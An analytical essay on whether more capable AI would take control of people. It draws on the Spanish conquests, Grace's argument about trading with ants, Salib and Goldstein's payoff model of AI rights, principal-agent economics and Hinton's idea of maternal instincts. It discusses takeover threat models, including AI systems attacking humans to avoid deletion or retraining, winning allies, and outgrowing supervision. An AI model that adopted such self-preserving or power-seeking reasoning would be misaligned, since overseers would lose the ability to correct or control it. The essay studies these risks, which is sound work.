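The research on apes and children partly provides the list that Brock asks for. The abilities that mattered seem to have been learning accurately from others, explaining things to them, cooperating in large numbers, and combining old inventions into new ones. Excellent short-term memory was not among them. Researchers can test AI systems for each of these four abilities, which would be more informative than asking whether the systems are smarter than people.

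The second half of Brock's demand is harder to meet from this case, because gorillas never organised against humans. They could not foresee what a road would bring, warn other groups, block the loggers or pass a law. People can do all of this, at least in principle, so we cannot tell from the history of gorillas how large an advantage machines would need to overcome people.

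## How small Spanish forces beat American empires

When the Spaniards arrived in the early sixteenth century, the peoples of Mexico and Peru sent spies, raised armies, made treaties and changed their tactics, which gorillas could not do against humans. They still lost to small groups of Spaniards who were no more intelligent than they were. So something other than intelligence must have given the Spaniards power over them.

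Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) offers these conquests as counterexamples to the common assumption that a machine in a single laboratory could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, warned that he was not a historian and had worked mostly from Wikipedia, so his account needs some corrections.

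### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

Hernán Cortés landed in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and perhaps 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way inland Cortés fought Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had surrounded but never conquered. After a couple of weeks the Tlaxcalans decided that the Spaniards would be more useful as allies.

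In November the emperor, Moctezuma, let the Spaniards into his capital, Tenochtitlan, and they took him hostage. The following spring the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, because the expedition was illegal. Cortés marched to the coast, surprised the newcomers and recruited the survivors. By the time he got back, the city was rising against the men he had left there. Moctezuma died in the fighting (Spanish and Aztec accounts disagree about who killed him), and the Spaniards fled by night with heavy losses.

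They survived because Tlaxcala took them in. Tlaxcalans helped them build 13 ships, and thousands of porters carried the parts over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. Meanwhile smallpox, which had arrived with the force sent to arrest Cortés, reached the capital and killed Moctezuma's successor after about eighty days in power. The final assault began in May 1521, and the city fell in August. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's army at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards therefore made up roughly 1 per cent of their own army.

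The Aztec defenders learned quickly. They tied captured swords to poles to use against horses, and drove stakes into the lake bed to trap the ships. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike, which is a reason to distrust any story in which the Aztecs lost because they were simple. Most historians now reject the best-known story of this kind, that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god.

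### Peru and the Indian Ocean

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but an epidemic had struck it and two brothers had just fought a civil war over the throne. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting, killed his lightly armed attendants and took him prisoner. Atahualpa's army was camped nearby but did not attack, probably in part because its commanders feared for his life.

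The Spaniards then ruled through Inca puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and rebelled in 1536. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital, Cuzco, where peoples the Incas had conquered fought on the Spanish side. The Spaniards finished the conquest in 1572, when the last independent Inca state fell, forty years after Pizarro had seized the emperor in an afternoon.

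Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out in 1506 to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons. Neither plague nor civil war explains his victories, though he too relied on local allies. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513, and the Portuguese never managed to close the Red Sea route to their rivals. Kokotajlo therefore overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that he had completed his plan by 1513.

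### How large an advantage the conquerors needed

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better" than its enemies'. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He therefore thinks the Spaniards must have had some advantage besides equipment, and he guesses that it was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests.

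In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave after reading some historians, Kokotajlo describes conquest as persuading people to obey. Each victory brings allies who help win the next, so the conqueror never has to fight everybody at once. Kokotajlo also plays down Spanish technology, saying that the guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

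Historians give less weight to Spanish cleverness than to other causes. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall names disease, divisions among local peoples and steel weapons as the main ones, and thinks the expeditions would probably have failed if any one had been missing. Ross Hassig treats the war in Mexico largely as a war among Mexican peoples, some of whom found the Spaniards useful. Camilla Townsend, who works from accounts in the Aztecs' language, emphasizes technology more. She traces it to the Old World's long head start in farming, which makes it a product of cumulative culture rather than better brains.

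Kokotajlo replies that smallpox played no part in Albuquerque's victories, reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had seized and lost the emperor, and killed Cortés's allies too. These facts show that disease was not the whole cause. But an epidemic that kills a ruler during a war does more damage than the death toll suggests, and in Peru one may have started the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

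The Spaniards were constantly fighting one another, and Kokotajlo is puzzled that no local ruler played them off against each other and came out on top. The historians also have a better answer to this, which is that Tlaxcala did something close to it. Tlaxcala used the Spaniards to destroy an enemy it had not been able to beat alone, but misjudged what would happen afterwards.

The conquistadors had quite a few failures, although Kokotajlo writes that they did not have many. Maya warriors drove off a Spanish expedition in 1517 and killed about half its men. Pánfilo de Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had surprised on the coast, led some 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four came back. In Chile the Mapuche, who had no emperor to kidnap, killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and stayed independent for about three hundred years. The Spaniards had much the same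 technology and experience in all these places, so a modest advantage was enough only where local conditions were right.

The conquests show that a group can dominate another without being more intelligent. This is compatible with Russell's claim that humans control gorillas because humans are more intelligent, since intelligence can be one of several sources of power. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI system no smarter than people might overpower them with somewhat better tools and strategy. If the historians are right, the system would also need allies and probably a crisis, and greater intelligence would help mainly by making these easier to obtain or exploit.

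The historians' account fits the failures better, so the conquests do not show that a small advantage is enough by itself. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for an AI's lack of practice at taking over the world. The conquests don't show this either, because the Spaniards had experience rather than greater intelligence.

This is only mildly reassuring, because people today are divided too. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which one group of humans has AI advisers and another does not. The group with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers rule through the humans who obey them. To prevent this, people would have to refuse a machine's help against their rivals. The Tlaxcalans, who had good reasons to hate the Aztecs, accepted Spanish help against them.

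### Why people do not trade with ants

Alliances are a form of trade, and the Spaniards made them when they needed soldiers and porters. A much stronger party might not bother to trade at all. People who expect the worst from AI sometimes point out that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that they don't, but argues that the reason would not apply to machines.

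Ants could do a lot of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, mending small cracks and chasing other insects off crops. Nobody can force them to do it. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. She also estimates that a colony could carry off 70 grams a day, based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass. That is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants would be cheaper than a human cleaner even at a job that humans find easy.

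Grace thinks the obstacle is communication. People cannot tell ants what they want done or what they will give in return, and ants may lack the memory to keep a promise. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AI systems can talk to people, so they don't face this obstacle.

Grace recognizes the main limit of her argument, which is that ants can do things humans can't, whereas machines may eventually do everything humans do. People would then be less useful to machines than talking ants would be to us. She answers that even an unskilled creature can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger party the trouble of killing it. But this is a poor trade for the weaker party, which makes it because the alternative is death and may have to make it again the next time it is in the way.

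Communication is not enough for trade either. Atahualpa could talk to his captors through interpreters, and he agreed to fill a room with gold and silver in return for his freedom. His people delivered roughly six tonnes of gold and twelve of silver. No court or army could make the Spaniards honor the bargain, and they kept the treasure and executed him in 1533.

### Contracts that make peace pay

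In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a remedy for this kind of problem. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability that plan ahead and have goals people do not share. The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or retrain it. The owner also has good reason to replace it with one that does more of what the owner wants. Because the system expects this, it has a reason to disable its owner first, along with anyone who would help the owner.

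Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs without contracts | Payoffs with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 |
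| Only the AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| Only humans attack | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Without contracts, if humans leave an AI alone, it gets 3,000 by staying peaceful and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets nothing by staying peaceful and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for it either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

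A promise not to attack would not help, because if either side broke it, there might be no court left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein also think that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would not be enough. Such a right burdens humans and gives them no direct benefit, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it.

They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In the model, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, while attacking could win 5,000. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has gained more than it could have won by attacking.

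This result depends on both sides caring about the distant future. If the value of future trades falls by a fraction *r* with each round, because the players are impatient or fear that the arrangement will collapse, endless trade is worth 3 ÷ *r*. That is more than 5,000 only if *r* is below 0.06 per cent. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just require more trades, but above this rate no number of trades is enough. The condition may be easy to meet if rounds are very short. The outcome depends on how much the two sides gain from trade each year compared with what a conqueror could seize, and in the model that prize stays at 5,000 however rich trade makes the victim.

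Contracts also leave war as a possible outcome. If the AI expects humans to attack, attacking is still its best reply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that the two sides then need to trust each other, with the amount of trust depending on the gains from trade. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to each side, the AI should trade only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that humans will. If trade is worth 10,000, about 17 per cent is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still dominate the systems easily, because a concession that people did not have to make is better evidence of their intentions.

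Salib and Goldstein cite research on people to show that trade discourages violence. In India, for example, cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. But Albuquerque sailed into the world's richest trading region and decided that seizing its ports would pay better than competing in them. He had little to fear from any court there, while traders in Indian cities live under a common government.

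The model also treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another, so it can't represent a group that sides with outsiders against its neighbours, as Tlaxcala did with the Spanish. Contracts could make such alliances between people and AI systems easier, because an AI with money could pay people to help it.

### When one side becomes much stronger

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AI systems that would run a real risk in a war with humans. If a system could win while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work, giving it rights would make no difference. In that case, they write, "we are dead either way". They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to be in that position.

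One of their examples suggests that people could lose a great deal before then. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side had an even chance. Each could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40 per cent. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, it could expect 76 per cent from war and humans only 4 per cent. Peace would still be better for both, but humans could now expect only between 4 and 24 per cent from it. If war also destroyed nothing, the AI would have no reason to offer humans more than the 5 per cent they could expect from fighting.

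The other reason for peace is that human work might stay valuable even if machines did every job better. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do them because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work.

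This works only if the AI is short of something people do not need. People can live without advanced chips, but not without energy. If energy were the scarce resource, a system that used less of it than a human worker would do better to take the human's share, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their case for rights would then fail. Human work could also lose its value for other reasons, even if machines never became strong enough to win a war.

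Contracts might help a system become that strong, since it could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or research into its own abilities. Salib and Goldstein would forbid such spending and fine offenders heavily. They also suggest people could keep the means to cripple production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that a machine that won a war would lose what it most wanted. They argue for accepting the risk because war is practically certain without AI rights. That prediction follows from the payoffs they chose, and if people could control such systems by other means, rights might add to the danger.

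Tlaxcala shows that legal rights can preserve some autonomy under a much stronger party. The Spanish Crown gave it a coat of arms and let it keep its own council, and the Tlaxcalans sent delegations to Spain to defend their privileges. They kept more autonomy than most of their neighbours. But they still had to pay the Crown a yearly tribute in maize, although they believed Cortés had promised to exempt them.

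## How rulers and owners control experts who know more

Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire but still had to obey King Charles of Spain, who had never seen it. Charles was 21 when Tenochtitlan fell, and he knew little about Mexico beyond what Cortés and his enemies wrote to him. In 1526 a royal judge arrived to investigate Cortés and suspended him as governor. A viceroy took charge in 1535, and Cortés spent much of his remaining life petitioning the Crown for what he thought it owed him.

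In ordinary life, too, people control experts who know more than they do. Patients can refuse a surgeon's advice, voters can remove a finance minister and shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, though few of them could do any of these jobs. Cases like these underlie the most common everyday objection to Russell's gorilla problem, which is that cleverer machines need not run the world because the cleverest humans don't.

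### Do the cleverest people rule?

Yann LeCun has made this objection for years. In 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote on social media that people would design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that he also said the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. At an Nvidia conference in 2025, he extended the comparison to superintelligent systems, according to Entrepreneur. In February 2026, he told an audience in India that academics and politicians already work with people smarter than themselves, and that this is the whole point of having staff, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026). By May, he was predicting that "everyone is going to be a boss", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

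LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, but he rejects Russell's inference that greater intelligence leads to control. He also argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines will lack the impulse to dominate. The point about staff does not depend on this, since companies employ plenty of ambitious people and mostly keep control of them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), where he writes that "the physicists are not running the world". He thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, not because he can outthink everybody else. Patel adds that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would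 have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Russell could reply that Stalin, unlike the brilliant prisoner, had a whole state at his disposal, but that would concede most of Patel's point about where power comes from.

Swedish military records allow a rough check on whether the best-paid men are also the most able, because for decades nearly all young men there took a cognitive test before service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the scores with later wages. Average ability rose with pay up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them (Fortune, 2023). Differences in prestige between occupations such as doctor, judge and member of parliament were also unrelated to cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). However,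 *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* disputes the levelling off, finding that the relationship gets steeper near the top.

Chief executives are a better test because they give orders as well as earning a lot. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied nearly all the men who ran Swedish companies. The median head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population on a combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height, measured at 18. But 5 per cent of a million men is 50,000, and Sweden has far fewer large companies than that, so most men who rank this high can't be running one. Adams and her colleagues conclude that such traits seem necessary for getting to the top but not sufficient.

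LeCun and Patel are therefore right that cleverness does not determine who leads. The Swedish data also show that leaders of large companies are usually much cleverer than average. A chief executive may be less able than her best engineer, but she can understand much of what he tells her.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call whoever delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows some things the principal does not, and does some things the principal cannot see. A surgeon knows better than her patient whether he needs an operation (hidden information), and he cannot see how carefully she operates while he is unconscious (hidden action).

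Neither would matter if principal and agent wanted exactly the same thing. In 2008 the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson measured the effect of differing interests in almost 100,000 house sales near Chicago. Estate agents who sold their own homes left them on the market about 9.5 days longer than their clients' homes, and got about 3.7 per cent more for them. If an estate agent personally earns 1.5 per cent of the price, an extra $10,000 brings her $150 on a client's house but nearly the whole $10,000 on her own, so she has more reason to hold out for it when the house is hers.

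*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) calls the gap between what the principal intended and what happens "agency loss". Principals can reduce it by monitoring the agent, as the Spanish Crown did when it sent a judge to Mexico. They can pay for results, so that the agent gains when they do. They can let agents compete for the work and replace the bad ones. They can also rely on the law to punish fraud and negligence. A patient can use all of these without knowing any surgery, because other experts act on his behalf. A second surgeon can give him an opinion, a hospital can publish its death rates and a lawyer can sue for him.

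No contract covers everything that might happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with the difficulty of giving a machine the right objective. In their example, a contract to supply peas may not specify what happens if the peas are rotten. When people contract with each other, courts and shared expectations fill many of these gaps. For example, a farm worker whose instructions mention only peas still knows not to trample the beans.

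### What happens when the agent is harder to check

Suppose an accountant can gain 10 by cheating her employer but loses 50 if he catches her, which happens with probability *p*. If she keeps the gain even when caught, cheating is worth 10 − 50*p* to her on average, so the threat deters her only when *p* is above one in five. If she has to give the gain back when caught, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 10 − 60*p*, so the threat deters her when *p* is above one in six.

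Now suppose that her work becomes more complicated and her employer catches less of it. The table assumes that she keeps the gain.

| Chance that the employer catches her | Average value of cheating if the penalty is 50 | Penalty that would have to be exceeded to deter her |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −2.5 | 40 |
| 20% | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 5 | 100 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 200 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 |

When detection becomes twenty times less likely, the penalty has to be twenty times larger. The penalty must also grow if her employer trusts her with more. If she could gain 100 rather than 10, every figure in the last column would be ten times as large. But no fine can take 1,000 from somebody who owns 300. Her employer could instead pay her so far above the going rate that losing the job would be a heavy penalty. Economists call such extra earnings agency rents, meaning what an agent gets beyond what it would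 otherwise take to hire her, because the principal cannot see everything.

All of this assumes that the penalty can be enforced. If she steals enough to buy the firm, or to leave for a country that won't send her back, the size of the penalty in the contract doesn't matter. It is also hard to threaten an agent with little to lose, such as Salib and Goldstein's AI system, which expects its owner to replace it whatever it does.

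### The exchange between Hanson and Carlier and Davidson

In 2019 and 2020, Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson and others debated whether any of this predicts catastrophe from much more capable agents. Christiano, an AI researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, some of them seek influence for its own sake, and people eventually lose the ability to change course. Hanson, an economist, read this as a claim about agency and replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019).

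Hanson expects agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to what agents do. If agents produce twice as much, their principals lose about twice as much to imperfect agency but still end up ahead. People would become worse off overall only if the losses grew much faster than the benefits, and Hanson knows of nothing in the academic work on agency that supports this. Economists have found that agency gets harder when more is hidden, results are noisy, an agent is hard to replace or agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Although their models typically assume agents who reason perfectly, the losses in those models are modest.

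He asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with more capable ones. For two real child kings, the outcome depended less on how able the minister was than on whether he could take the king's place. Louis XIV of France inherited the throne at four. His chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, was born in Italy and had no hope of becoming king of France. Mazarin brought the monarchy through a civil war and died in 1661 with a fortune of about 35 million livres, an agency rent that left the king secure. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, had a claim to the throne. Richard took the crown within three months, and the boy disappeared.

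Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson consulted several economists and answered Hanson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They report that Christiano told them his scenario does not need unusually large rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer and give humans, until then the only powerful group, a competitor. Christiano compares this with the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The danger comes later, when the systems use what they have earned, which agency models don't cover. Carlier and Davidson give the example of a worker who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, whose death would not count as an agency rent.

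Nearly all models of agency assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they rule out accidents like the one in Russell's cancer example. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that one could easily write a model without that assumption. A principal who wants less carbon dioxide might reward any reduction, not knowing that one way to achieve it would kill everyone. Garrett suggests that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately. The lack of disasters in their models is therefore not evidence that disasters cannot happen.

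Hardly any papers study very large gaps in ability. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company that exploits its customers' mistakes. This weakens Hanson's point about agents who reason perfectly, because the principals in those models usually reason perfectly too, so the agents know more but are not more intelligent. A small change in the models' assumptions can also change the best contract completely.

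Carlier and Davidson think new economic models could estimate the size of AI agents' rents. Complex tasks that are hard to monitor would raise these rents, and competition among cheap copies would lower them. They are less convincing when they write that people who could not hold AI systems to their contracts would promptly realise this and stop using the systems. An employer who catches 1 per cent of the cheating may not realise for a long time that the contracts are failing, and may keep using the systems anyway if his competitors do.

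Hanson mainly wanted to put the burden of proof on those who think AI is a special case. That is reasonable for systems about as capable as their users, because a lot of research on human agents then applies. For systems far more capable than their users, two papers are too few to establish what normally happens. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* applies the economics more confidently, and argues that economists already have terms for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Those terms may well be right, but they don't show whether remedies that work on estate agents would be strong enough.

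### Why corporations have not taken over

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) questions whether intelligence would win out over other advantages, such as money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and adds that elephants do not rule gnats despite being more intelligent. AI systems might own nothing, have no vote, receive no pay and be distrusted everywhere, which could keep them weak however intelligent they were. She allows that persuasive systems might still talk people into handing over power.

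One reply is that humans differ too little in ability for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace doubts this, citing chess, where about 2,000 rating points separate the best human players from the worst, and computers took from the 1950s until 1997 to get from amateur play to beating the world champion. But chess is an awkward example for her, because ability decides the result when the gap is that large and nothing else matters. Under the standard formula, a player rated 2,000 points below her opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Grace's case is strongest where other things matter, as they do in most of politics and business. The elephant example helps her less, because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything.

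Grace's other objection is that the argument for catastrophe from AI would also apply to corporations. Companies pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and they can do things far beyond any individual, such as designing an airliner. If a powerful entity with somewhat wrong goals were enough for disaster, corporations should already have taken control of the future. They cause real problems, but most people do not expect them to end humanity. Grace suggests some possible differences between corporations and AI, including that corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them to some extent, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to pose the same danger. She argues that the case for AI catastrophe has to include such differences, because otherwise it would wrongly predict catastrophe from corporations too.

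Corporations can be controlled largely because they consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and they have a strong reason to do so if the company plans something that would also harm them, such as poisoning the air. Corporations are also slow because they decide things in meetings, so courts and parliaments, which are slow too, have some chance of keeping up. If a company grows dangerous, its rivals can sue it and governments can use force against it. A company that consisted of AI systems would have fewer employees to object and could act much faster. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, which he finds more plausible than one machine outwitting the world.

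These restraints have failed before. Early in the nineteenth century the English East India Company ruled much of India and had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Its directors in London could wait a year for the answer to a letter, while their employees in Bengal made private fortunes. Parliament was able to bring the Company under control in stages, and end its rule in 1858, because the directors and most of the shareholders lived under British law. The people of Bengal had no comparable hold over the Company, which went on collecting taxes there through the famine of 1770, when perhaps millions died. So even when owners control a powerful agent, their control protects them but not necessarily anyone else.

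### Which conditions AI would share

An expert can know far more than her employer and still take orders, which weakens the claim that machines would control people for the same reason that people control gorillas. But delegation among humans depends on several conditions, and AI would meet only some of them.

The gap in ability between experts and the people who control them is usually small. A patient cannot operate on himself, but he can follow an explanation and notice when two surgeons contradict each other. If no human could follow a machine's explanation, he would need another machine to assess it. Grace, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks AI tools could narrow the gap, but the tools can do so only as long as people can trust them.

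Human experts also share most of their employers' needs. A corrupt finance minister breathes the same air as the voters, keeps his savings in the same currency and fears prison, so even if he is selfish, he has reasons not to wreck the country. An AI system needs electricity and working computers, but it doesn't need food or clean air, and it can't be imprisoned.

People could hire rival AI systems and have one company's model check another's work. Grace thinks distrust would also put AI systems at a disadvantage when they compete with humans for jobs. However, copying a model could weaken competition as well as strengthen it. Economists expect identical agents to bid against one another because each wants the pay for herself, but copies of a single model might all have the same goal and so have no reason to compete. They would probably make the same mistakes too. Unlike a dishonest accountant,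 who harms the firms she works for, a faulty popular model could cause harm wherever people use it.

In other ways, AI systems are much easier to supervise than people. An owner can read a system's records, test it in thousands of invented situations, erase its memory and retrain it, none of which an employer can do to an accountant. This could make misconduct far more likely to be detected than in any human job, if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

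Supervision also takes time, and employers delegate to save time. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants and insists that "we will still be their boss". In the same conversation he says that a laboratory gets breakthroughs by giving good scientists "a very long leash". He is talking about humans, but owners of very capable machines would also be tempted to supervise less, because they would lose more by checking each step as the machines became more able.

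Giving an agent a lot of freedom is fairly safe when other people will help keep that agent in check. Charles could dismiss Cortés from across the Atlantic because the judges, settlers and soldiers in Mexico treated a royal order as binding. If they had all preferred Cortés, Charles could not have enforced the order. A government or company that replaced its clerks, auditors and guards with AI systems could still issue orders, but it would depend on AI systems to enforce them on other AI systems.

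## Where a mother's care and a tame animal's obedience come from

AI systems that enforced a government's orders would endanger that government only if they had some reason to disobey. Similarly, Russell's claim that machines would gain control over people, as people gained control over gorillas, holds only if the machines use their greater strength to take control. Stronger parties don't always do this. A mother could do almost anything to her newborn baby, yet she usually gets up at night to feed it. A large dog could kill a toddler who pulls its ears, but it usually walks away.

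### Whether machines would want to dominate

Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun think people expect clever machines to be domineering because the cleverest animals they know are. Humans descend from primates that competed for rank, and the winners left more descendants. Machines have no such ancestors. In a post that Futurism quoted, LeCun wrote that humans have hardwired drives for "dominance or submission" because they evolved as a hierarchical social species. In his view, builders can choose which drives an AI assistant has. He has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone and, he says, have no wish to dominate anyone. The example is imperfect because adult males do fight over females. Pinker once joked that women are highly intelligent beings who evolved without the urge to conquer.

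Intelligence and a desire for power are different things. But hunters in eastern Congo killed gorillas for meat, without wanting to rule them. Russell argues that machines would similarly seek power as a means to their other goals, so leaving out a drive to dominate would not stop them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds this reply weak and speculative. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), he points out that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and that the programs are no harder to control now than when they lost to amateurs. However, his earlier paper with Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), explains why chess is poor evidence. A chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. It could not protect its off switch because nothing in its calculations represents a switch. Developers have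 strong reasons to build systems that do understand their own situation, since these would be more useful.

### Why intelligence does not settle what a machine wants

The orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, supports Pinker and LeCun up to a point. If it is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human without aiming to rule anyone. But the thesis also rules out the hope, which many people find natural, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out for itself what is right and do it. Russell traces the argument against this hope to the philosopher David Hume, who held that we can reason about how to get what we want but cannot determine what to want by reason alone. A machine might therefore understand human morality perfectly without adopting it as a goal.

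The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how likely each goal is, so it gives no reason to expect a random or hostile goal. Predicting what a machine will want requires looking at how people made it and which versions they kept.

One can also accept the thesis and agree with Russell about instrumental goals, because the thesis concerns ends, not the means to them. A machine with a kind final goal would have instrumental goals too. For example, a mother who wants her child to live has a reason to stay alive herself and to keep the key to the medicine cabinet out of the child's reach.

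### Hinton's proposal

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep machines submissive would not work, because they would be much smarter than people and would find ways around any restriction. Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton suggested giving them "maternal instincts" instead. Hinton said the only model of a more intelligent thing under the control of a less intelligent one "is a mother being controlled by her baby".

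A mother caring for her baby is the only common example of someone serving a person who is far less able. Surgeons, finance ministers and engineers also work for people who know less than they do, but the gap in ability is much smaller.

A baby barely controls its mother. She comes when it cries, but she decides what the crying means and whether the baby gets milk or a nap. She will hold it still for a vaccination while it screams. The baby is protected, but it has no supremacy and very little autonomy. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), which draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, describes it as normal for carers to go against what someone wants at the moment to promote that person's flourishing. Carers also aim to raise people who can care for others in turn. Children gain autonomy by growing up, and within twenty years most can reason as well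 as their mothers. People could not catch up in this way with machines that kept improving.

Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher, told Egan that Hinton's approach was "the wrong way to frame it" and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, would rather develop collaborative relationships between people and AI. Both objections are persuasive about what people would lose under Hinton's arrangement, but less so as replies to his claim that nothing better will be available. Collaboration, like the contracts that Salib and Goldstein propose, depends on each side having something the other needs.

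By Russell's standard, Hinton gives up human supremacy from the start and hopes that the machines' kindness will make up for it. He is open about this. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother* reports on a talk in Toronto in spring 2026, in which one of his slides described machines that want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential".

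### Why mothers care

Mothers care for their babies because, over many generations, females that did so had more surviving offspring, who inherited the tendency. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers worked out how far this care should go. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours care for one of them as long as it helps that child more than it harms the others. The child is twice as related to itself as to a full brother or sister, so selection favours demanding care until the harm to them is twice the benefit to itself.

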